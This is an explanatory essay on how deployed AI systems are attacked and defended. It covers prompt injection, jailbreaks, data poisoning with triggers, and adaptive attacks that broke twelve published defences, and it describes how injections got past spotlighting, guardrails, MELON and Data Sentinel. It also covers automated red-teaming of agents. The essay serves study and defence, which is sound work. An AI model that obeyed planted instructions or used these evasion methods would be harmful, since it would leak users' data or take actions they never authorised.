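# Attackers and defenders of deployed AI systems, and how the news and companies see the contest

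## How deployed AI systems can be attacked

A deployed AI system is an AI model inside a product or process used outside the developer's laboratory, such as a customer-service chatbot, the software that reads road signs for a car, or an assistant that sorts email. Many newer ones run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. People can manipulate all of these systems through the material they process. Someone may change what a model does by writing an email, editing a web page or sticking tape on a road sign, without breaking into any computer. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such manipulation, is older than today's chatbots. The US standards agency NIST publishes the field's reference vocabulary, most recently in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

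### Weapon, malfunction, target

The phrase "AI security" covers several different problems, and it is rarely clear from a headline which one is meant. Often it refers to attacks carried out with AI. In *AI is supercharging cyberattacks*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that most companies "aren't ready" for automated hacking and AI-powered scams. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) describes security chiefs who have bigger budgets but cannot decide how to spend them against AI-powered attacks.

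AI can also go wrong without an attacker, as when a chatbot invents a source or gets a sum wrong. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws outside their field. So does Sander Schulhoff, a researcher who runs public contests in attacking AI models. In his post *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he counts invented facts, bias and arithmetic errors as problems of safety or capability.

The third kind of trouble, and the subject here, is an attack on the AI system itself, in which somebody deliberately feeds it input that turns it against its owner, its user or its developer's rules. The blog Educated Guesswork discusses all three kinds together, which few news stories do, and they can overlap. On Lenny's Podcast, in *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, Schulhoff described a group that first tricked Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and then used it as a weapon, getting it to carry out a cyberattack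 by splitting the work into requests that each looked innocent.

### The main kinds of attack

The kinds of attack differ mostly in what the attacker can access. With an adversarial example, the attacker alters, often slightly, the input to a model that sorts things into classes, so that the model misclassifies it. The usual illustration is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a car's vision system mistakes for a speed-limit sign. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the right alteration with the same mathematics used to train models, adjusting the picture instead of the model. Schulhoff knows of no one who has used such an attack on real traffic.

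Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Developers gather training text from all over the web, and some public datasets are lists of web addresses. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning a fairly small share of the training data can be enough to tie a behaviour to a trigger. For example, a model might summarise documents well until one contains a certain phrase, and then produce nonsense.

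A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse, and a user needs only a chat window to attempt one. In a very mild case, a user might get insults from a model that normally declines to insult people by asking it to play a foul-tempered pirate who has just met the user's brother. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why jailbreaks work. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse. Refusal training also covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so a model may be able to process a request in a rare language but not have learned to refuse it.

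Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form the attacker types it in. Schulhoff imagines a website that writes a story from whatever idea a visitor enters; a malicious visitor enters an order to drop the story and explain how to build a bomb instead. A real case, in Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), is the car dealership whose chatbot someone tricked into selling a car for $1. (Usage varies. Schulhoff speaks of jailbreaking when there is only a user and a model, and of prompt injection when a developer's instructions stand in between. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak by its aim, getting round restrictions, so a single input can be both.)

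In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never interacts with the system directly. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds invisible text to their CV that tells the model to approve the application. The recruiter becomes the victim just by opening the file.

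### An email assistant, step by step

Indirect injection matters most for AI agents, models that take actions through tools such as sending email, editing files or browsing. Schulhoff's standard illustration is an assistant with access to a user's inbox. Filled out with the ordinary workings of an agent, it runs like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to read today's email and forward anything operational to the chief of staff.
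2. The assistant's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools into one long text, and passes that text to the model.
3. The model's output is a request to read the inbox. Conventional software carries it out and adds the messages to the end of the text.
4. One message comes from a stranger. It contains a sentence meant for the assistant, asking it to send the same material to an outside address.
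5. The model continues the text with a request to send mail to that address. The assistant has permission to send mail, so the software sends it.
6. The model forwards the operational emails to the chief of staff as well, and the user sees a finished job.

Nobody stole a password, and every piece of conventional software worked as its programmers intended.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had built an automated attacker to search for weaknesses, and it planted an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI found this attack itself and used it to strengthen the product, so the demonstration is evidence that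 such an attack is possible, not that a crime took place.

### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

The weakness resembles an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form that asks for, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate so that nothing in the data can run as a command. David C thinks the resemblance misleads people who know web security, because they expect a similar fix.

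A language model has no separate input for commands. It receives everything as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. A developer's instruction and a sentence in an email both work by making some continuations more likely than others.

Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the system, from the user or from a tool, and they train models to rank those sources. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how much the tags matter inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the tag. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening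 in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Its results there depended almost entirely on how the text sounded rather than how it was tagged. For the passages where the model had reasoned to itself, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's own reasoning. Without any tags, the average was 83%. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words, it was again 85%, with only 2% for the user.

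This finding is about how a model represents text, not how it behaves. But Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The share that succeeded rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where it measured the most. That result is a correlation, so their experiment is stronger evidence. When they reworded a set of injected texts to keep the argument but drop the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

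It is less clear whether prompt injection is a permanent problem. David C writes that it may never go away in the way SQL injection can. At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that ranks software risks, still called it an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. The results of Ye and colleagues don't rule out a model that really tracks where text comes from, and their diagnosis implies that such a model would resist attacks unlike any in its training.

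### From a wrong answer to a harmful act

A fooled chatbot that can only talk produces bad text, which may embarrass the company that runs it. An attacker can do more harm if the model can also call tools. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies, and advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call.

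Deployed AI systems can be easy to attack, as happened with MathGPT, a website that solved maths problems. Schulhoff told Lenny's Podcast that the site had an early OpenAI model write code for each problem, then ran that code on the server that hosted the site. Somebody asked for different code, obtained the site's secret OpenAI access key, and reported it. The same trick would have gained nothing of value if the site had only displayed the code or had run it in an isolated container.

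Permissions also add up across systems. In the same interview, the host, Lenny Rachitsky, said a researcher had found that a harmless-looking agent at ServiceNow, a business-software company, could recruit more powerful agents to change database records and send emails.

Schulhoff's rule is that a user can make an AI system leak any data it can access and perform any action it can take. Attacks often fail, so the rule is too strong as a description, but it is a sensible design assumption because an attacker can usually try again.

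### How testers count successes

Repeated attempts also make the published numbers hard to interpret. The usual measure, the attack success rate, can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the chance of at least one success within a stated number of attempts. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1% and *k* is 100, that chance is about 63%, so either figure could accurately be reported as the same system's attack success rate.

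Who chose the attacks matters just as much. A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, a person or program designs or tunes the attack against the particular defence being tested, keeping what works. Guardrails are separate filters that check what goes into or comes out of a model. Schulhoff objects that their makers advertise 99% success on static lists of attacks written to fool other models.

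His second argument is that there are so many possible prompts (he puts the count at a one followed by a million zeros) that no test can cover a meaningful share of them. This is weaker than it sounds, because a test, like a poll, needs only a fair sample. A static list isn't a fair sample of attacks, because attackers search for prompts that work instead of drawing them from the list or anything like it. Defences with excellent static scores have fared badly against these attackers.

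### Schulhoff's claim

Schulhoff is better qualified than most to judge this. He co-founded Learn Prompting, which teaches people to use language models, in 2022. He later organised HackAPrompt, a contest that, according to AI Engineer, drew more than 600,000 attack prompts against three models. His argument reached a wide audience on 21 December 2025, when Lenny's Podcast released his interview with Rachitsky as *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*.

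The interview has led to the claim that the public hears about what AI can do and whose jobs it may take, while companies remain exposed to attacks on the AI they already run. The part about companies comes from Schulhoff. He says they buy protection that doesn't work, more from ignorance than from bad faith, and that people with a conventional security background often never ask what happens if someone tricks the model. "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain," he says. The interview gives much less support for the part about public attention. Rachitsky, not Schulhoff, called the subject "something that not enough people are talking about", and neither man compared its coverage with that of job losses or any other topic.

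Schulhoff also has a commercial interest, because his organisations sell courses in attacking and securing AI, a certification exam, private red-teaming (attacking a client's system, with consent, to find its weaknesses) and advice to companies. He promoted the course during the interview. A company convinced that filters are useless and expertise is scarce would be a likely customer, which is a reason to check what he says against other evidence. Some of his claims go against that interest, such as his advice that in 99% of cases companies needn't worry about these attacks because a chatbot without tools or private data can't do much harm. He also predicted real-world harm within a year, and that year is nearly over.

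The 99% figure narrows the claim considerably. By Schulhoff's own account, the companies in danger are the few whose systems both take in material from strangers and can act on it.

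## Why defences that pass their tests fail against attackers who adapt

The best evidence for Schulhoff's complaint that companies buy protection that doesn't work comes from an experiment he helped to run. In October 2025 he and thirteen co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) that they had broken twelve well-known defences for language models. Most of the twelve had stopped almost every attack in their designers' own tests. As the paper's title suggests, attackers can adapt to a defence after it has been built. Researchers who worked on spam filters had described this problem in 2004, and researchers who worked on image recognition ran into it repeatedly between 2017 and 2020.

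### The advantage of moving second

A company that deploys a defence has committed itself. Its filter or its specially trained model stays as it is until the next update, and in the meantime anyone can look for a way past it. Let *d* stand for the defence, *a* for an attack, and *S*(*a*, *d*) for the success rate of that attack against that defence. The attacker, who already faces *d*, will use whichever *a* makes *S* largest. A static test measures only the success of some older attack, *a*₀. The attacker could use *a*₀ too, and will if nothing works better, so

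max over *a* of *S*(*a*, *d*) ≥ *S*(*a*₀, *d*).

A static test therefore gives only a lower bound on the success rate an attacker could achieve. If *a*₀ often succeeds, the defence is weak, but if it never succeeds, that rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%. Testing against a thousand old attacks has the same limitation, because the best attack on the list sets the bound.

Imagine two attacks and two filters, where each filter always stops one of the attacks and never stops the other. If the attacker has to choose first, the defender installs the matching filter and the success rate is 0%. If the defender has to choose first, the attacker uses the other attack and the rate is 100%. A defender who tests the installed filter only on the attack it stops will measure 0% and feel safe. In general,

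min over *d* of max over *a* of *S*(*a*, *d*) ≥ max over *a* of min over *d* of *S*(*a*, *d*),

which means that the attacker does at least as well by choosing after the defender as by choosing before.

We can't tell from this how large the gap is. It would be zero for a defence that really worked. But there is reason to expect a large gap, because designers know the old attacks and build their defences with those attacks in mind. The attacks on the list are then the ones the defence is most likely to stop. Only experiments can show how far the bound falls short in practice.

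### Spam filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the players take turns. Spammers had learned to get past filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Whenever filters began to catch these tricks, spammers switched to new ones.

In one experiment, the researchers used 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. Their filter, a naive Bayes classifier, adds up the evidence from each word for or against spam. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When a simulated spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. The researchers then changed the filter to calculate which innocent-looking messages the spammer could have made from spam, and it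 missed only 93.

This recovery depended on knowing what the spammer would do. When the researchers let both sides keep moving, the contest never settled. The spammer's favourite innocent words turned up in so much spam that the next filter no longer treated them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, which made them look innocent again to the filter after that, and the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels. (It still did better in every round than a filter that ignored the spammer.)

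The experiment also assumed that each side knew the other's methods and costs. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a filter perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about the filter to get past it. People raised the same objection about language models two decades later.

### Altered images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They calculated barely visible changes to a series of unrelated photographs that made a well-known image classifier label them all as ostriches. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but it was never right after much smaller calculated changes. Testing it only with random noise would have made it look fairly sturdy. Some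 of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker doesn't always need a copy of the target.

Early attempts to make networks correctly classify pictures altered to fool them mostly failed, and by 2017 many researchers were trying to detect and reject such pictures instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten of the detection methods they tested. Against attacks tailored to them, five methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

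One of the ten trained a network to put altered pictures into a class of their own. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the altered pictures that Carlini and Wagner made without taking the detector into account. When they ran the same attack program on the combined network, including the detector, the attack succeeded every time. The changes to the pictures had to be only about 10% larger on average.

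### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the order of moves into training itself. Ordinary training makes a model's average error small. They proposed to make the average error small after an attacker has done the worst that the rules allow:

min over θ of E₍*x*,*y*₎∼*D* [ max over δ in Δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

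θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An input, such as a picture, is *x*, and its correct label is *y*. *D* is the distribution that such pairs come from, and E means the average over it. δ is the attacker's change to the picture, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner part, the attacker picks δ to make the loss as large as possible for a given model. In the outer part, the trainer, who still moves first, anticipates the attacker's choice and picks θ so that even this worst loss is small on average.

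Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it. Their program starts from a random point within Δ and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the step leads outside Δ, the program moves back to the nearest allowed point. Then it takes another step, and so on. The trainer uses the resulting picture as a training example, updates the model, and has the program attack the updated model. This kind of adversarial training differs from training on a stock of old attacks mainly because the attacks change along with the model.

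Their best model for handwritten digits got more than 89% right against the strongest attacks they tried. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%, at a time when ordinary networks got about 95% of the unaltered photographs right. This was an improvement on networks that such attacks fooled nearly every time, but it did not solve the problem.

If the loss is small for every δ in Δ, no allowed attack works. But the training program might miss the worst δ, and real attackers don't have to stay within Δ. For example, tape on a stop sign changes a few pixels a great deal, so a Δ that allows only small changes to each pixel doesn't include it.

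Adversarial training was nevertheless one of the few defences to survive the next round of tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. They broke six completely and one partially, and the two that remained both used adversarial training. (One of them was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 47% on CIFAR-10 this time.)

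Attack programs follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and the seven broken defences all made the gradient useless. Some passed the picture through a processing step that had no usable gradient, and others added randomness. The attack programs then failed, which made the defences look strong even though pictures that would fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues found a simple way round the processing steps. They ran the defence normally to get the model's answer, then calculated the gradient as if the step had done nothing. That was nearly true, because a step designed to clean up a picture leaves most of it unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences.

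Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can work.

Almost no papers on such defences included adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences and got past all of them, though almost all had passed some adaptive test. The researchers needed no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that once broke a different one, without adapting it to their own.

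Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so getting past all of them doesn't show how often defences fail in general. "Got past" also means that accuracy fell well below what the designers had reported, though not always to zero. Still, all thirteen had passed peer review at top conferences. An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound on how well an attacker could do, and how good that bound is depends on the effort put into the attack.

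Adversarial training has held up since then, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to larger models, doesn't protect against kinds of input changes that the training left out, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Twelve defences for language models

Δ is hard to define for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that image researchers could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by, say, 8 steps out of 255, whereas someone attacking a language model can write anything. Success is also harder to define than it is for image labelling, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers often leave that judgement to another model, which an attack may fool too. Rando and colleagues also mention a more hopeful view,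 that jailbreaks might be the simpler problem because a model only has to avoid certain behaviour whatever the context, while an image classifier has to get every picture right.

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot the lesson when they moved from images to language. Designers of defences went back to fixed lists of known attacks, or ran general-purpose attack programs on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues therefore attacked twelve defences in earnest. They describe all their attackers as following one loop: propose some candidate texts, score how close each comes to success, select the best, and update the way of proposing new ones. They used four kinds of attacker:

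- A gradient-based program works out from the model's internals which word fragments to swap. The researchers consider such programs unreliable for text and used one on a single defence.
- A reinforcement-learning program is a language model that writes attacks and that the researchers keep training towards whatever scored well. For each test case it got 32 sessions of five attempts.
- A search program has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, rather as a breeder works from the best animals. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
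- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and its use of tools, but they didn't know which defence they faced, if any.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack program can learn to score well without defeating the defence. In one case, the program raised its score by repeating a phrase over and over, which showed nothing about the defence.

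Seven of the twelve defences can be added to an existing agent, and their results are easy to compare. The test was AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an attacker plants text for the agent to read. In the table, the static figures are the share of scenarios in which one standard AgentDojo attack worked, and the search figures are the share in which the search program found at least one working attack within 800 queries. The second column gives the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completed.

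| Defence | Tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Static (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Static (GPT-5 Mini) | Search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
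| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns clearly illustrate the lower bound. The static attack never worked, with or without a defence, so it couldn't distinguish a protected system from an unprotected one. The search found working attacks in 47% to 81% of scenarios. In the Gemini columns, the static attack already got past five of the seven defences in 15% to 28% of scenarios, so the usual summary of the paper, that attack success rose from near zero to above 90%, describes what designers had reported better than it describes these runs.

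#### Why each family failed

Three of the twelve defences consist only of extra wording. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. (Schulhoff, who helped to break this defence, had written a guide to it in 2024.) Both are designed for attacks that distract the model from the user's task. The successful attacks instead presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required, so emphasising the user's task did not stop them. The third, RPO, adds wording that a program has tuned against earlier jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in 98% of cases on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

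Another three defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Their designers mostly prepared the examples in advance, so the model learned to resist those attacks but not new ones. MetaSecAlign's designers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search program succeeded in 96% of scenarios. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case it tried against the other two defences. Many of its successful texts imitated system instructions, which fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models judge the source of a text largely by how it sounds. The method of Mądry and colleagues avoids the main mistake of these defences by generating new attacks against the current model at every training step, but it needs a well-defined set of attacks to search.

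The four guardrails in the study are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. A guardrail is usually a neural network, like the model it protects, so an attacker can search for text that fools both at once, just as Carlini and Wagner did with pictures. The search program received the guardrail's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Many of the texts that got through read like ordinary office notes about procedure. A guardrail strict enough to stop them would also stop many legitimate messages. With Protect AI or PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro already completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, instead of 74%. Nasr and colleagues still think guardrails are worth having against careless or unskilled attackers.

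The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a hidden key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the key doesn't come back, something in the text has presumably taken control. The attacker got past this by redefining the task in terms so mild that the key still came back, while the main model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise in place of the user's request. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from the text. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the search program got past MELON in 76% of scenarios without knowing how it worked. Given a full description, the program soon found attacks that took effect only in the first run, and it succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

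People as a group did better than the search program. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

### Was the test fair?

The researchers deliberately gave the attackers generous budgets, to find out whether anyone could break a defence rather than how much effort it would take. A company may reasonably care about the effort, but the successful attacks took fairly few queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically found its first working attack in 13 queries with no defence and in 14 to 46 with one. For GPT-5 Mini, the medians ran from 38 to 110. These figures exclude scenarios in which the search failed. The lack of feedback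 is a bigger practical obstacle, because someone who emails a stranger's assistant doesn't normally see what it does. An attacker can buy a subscription to an assistant on general sale and practise on it, but a company's private system is harder to practise against.

Some of the attackers also had unusual access. The gradient-based program needed the model's internals, and the reinforcement-learning attacker used the probabilities that models assign to words and read the methods section of each defence's paper. Lowd and Meek's complaint applies here too. Security researchers usually reply with a principle that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that defenders should assume the enemy knows the system because sooner or later the enemy will. The results suggest that knowledge helped but wasn't essential. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still beat it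 in 76% of scenarios, and the contestants had no description of the defences either.

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on whatever benchmark its designers had used, so a successful attack could mean getting harmful instructions in one case, an unauthorised email in another, and a fixed harmless phrase in a third. They warn against using their figures to rank the defences. These differences don't affect their main claim, which compares each defence only with its own reported results.

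In the contest, often only a small share of attempts succeeded. On one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON, and 0.4% worked with it. MELON helped greatly by this measure, even though it was broken by the measure in the table. Which measure matters depends on how many tries the attacker gets and whether anyone notices the failures. In several other challenges, the success rate was higher with a defence than without. I would not read much into this, since differences in contestants' skill and practice could easily produce it.

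A company would also rarely use just one defence, and Nasr and colleagues evaluated defences one at a time. They say that attacks kept working when they combined several guardrails, but they give no figures for those combinations. They do give figures for guardrails added to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign alone and in 64% with PIGuard added, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 38%. The experiment can't rule out that better filters would offer a better trade-off between security and usefulness.

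The researchers also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most of the attacks in their scenarios would have been bound to fail against them. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. Their result of twelve out of twelve therefore applies only to defences that rely on a model to resist or recognise bad text.

### Defences since 2025

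Many designers now test their defences against attackers who adapt, and their results mostly agree with those of Nasr and colleagues, though the gap between static and adaptive attacks is often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each existing defence it tested. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% with one small open model, and by 11.5 percentage points with another. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest in the static test, and adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against this group. The paper gives two reasons for the gap. Existing defences judge each piece of incoming text instead of checking whether an action serves the user's task, and the examples used in adversarial training cover too few kinds of attack.

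*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which an attacker built to revise its strategy over hundreds of rounds tried to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easier for a known secret, because a program can compare outgoing text with the secret itself. A program has no similarly simple way to check whether the user wanted to send an email.

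Attacks described as "adaptive" still vary widely in the effort behind them. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a change to a model's internal design that keeps track of where each piece of text came from. This cut the success rate of two attacks from about half to less than 2%, although both had full access to the model's weights. The change directly addresses the weakness that Ye and colleagues diagnosed. But both attacks are existing general methods, and one is the same gradient-based program that Nasr and colleagues found unreliable for text. Tramèr and colleagues warned in 2020 about reusing old attacks in this way, so the defence still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

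Limits on the number of attempts matter in the same way. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence, which is good practice, but stops after ten rounds. Nasr and colleagues' search program typically needed 13 queries to succeed even against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set-ups differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but ten rounds looks like a short trial.

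Some other designers train a fresh attacker against each defended model, as in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). Others use a second language model as the attacker, which reads each reply and revises its next attempt, as in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026). *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which rewrites prompts to stop jailbreaks, was tested only against fixed attacks, but its designers expressly claim no protection against an attacker who knows the rewriting rule, so a buyer can at least take that limit into account.

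In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues insisted that adaptive attacks could not be automated because every defence needed its own careful tuning, but AI agents can now do the adapting. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes sixteen AI agents at a time searching for injections and sharing notes on what worked. Attacks from a public contest had by then almost stopped working on the newest Gemini models. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario for 150 queries when any of three weaker Gemini models attacked it, but only 87% of scenarios when the attacker was Argon itself. Researchers with only the weaker attackers would therefore have reported a perfect score, even though their test was properly adaptive.

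## How developers search for attacks and train against them

Companies that build AI models can search for attacks before release, then train the next model on what they find. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice in industry. Red-teamers or automated programs find an input that makes a model misbehave. Engineers then reproduce the failure, which takes repeated runs because a model may obey a planted instruction once and ignore it the next time. They train the model on the attack, adjust the model's guardrails and monitoring, release the update and start again.

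The released model stays fixed until the next update, so it also needs to resist attacks that nobody at the company found. If it resists only the attacks in its training data, the developer has spent more money to repeat the mistake made in StruQ and MetaSecAlign.

### The Atlas browser

In December 2025, OpenAI released a security update for Atlas, the browser whose agent resigned on a user's behalf in the company's demonstration. OpenAI made the update because its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injection. The update included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it.

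The attacker, like one of those that Nasr and colleagues used, is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, so it earns a reward when an attack works. OpenAI chose this method because a harmful task in a browser can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and only at the end is it clear whether the attack has worked. A single attempt runs like this:

1. The attacker drafts an injection meant to cause some harmful action, such as an unauthorised bank transfer.
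2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which works out what the browser agent would do on coming across that text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the draft in light of the record and tries again, usually several times.
5. It submits a final version.

The record in step 3 gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, because the company doesn't show users its agents' full reasoning. An outsider may see only that an injection failed. OpenAI's attacker can tell from the record whether the agent overlooked the text, recognised it as an attack, or nearly obeyed but stopped over one detail, and each calls for a different revision. OpenAI also has the model's weights, knows its own defences and can spend far more on computing than most attackers.

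When the attacker finds a new attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and the model's safety instructions. If criminals start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same process.

OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. The company described its method but published no success rates from before and after the update, so its account doesn't show how much safer Atlas became. Seven months later, it published much more data, this time about a successor called GPT-Red.

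### Training attacker and defender together

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how they trained it through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a main GPT-5 model. Each round has the same structure:

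1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and one of several defender models.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a search result, and a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one attack.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, in which case GPT-Red earns nothing.
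5. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. The program updates both models.

The defender has to finish its task as well as resist the attack. A model can refuse a jailbreak, but an agent facing an indirect injection, such as an instruction planted in an email, has to ignore the instruction and still use the rest of the email. If it were rewarded only for resisting attacks, it could score well by quitting whenever anything looked odd.

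The rules limit GPT-Red to what a realistic outsider might control. It can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and can query the defender a limited number of times. It often also sees the probabilities that the defender assigned to each word, which can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail result would hide. If a revision raises the chance of a harmful action from one in a million to one in a thousand, the defender will almost certainly resist both versions, but the probabilities show that the second is closer to working.

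In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new trick, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next trick. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so both sides were learning something that lasted. The spam contest that Dalvi and colleagues simulated looks similar, but in that contest each side kept returning to old moves.

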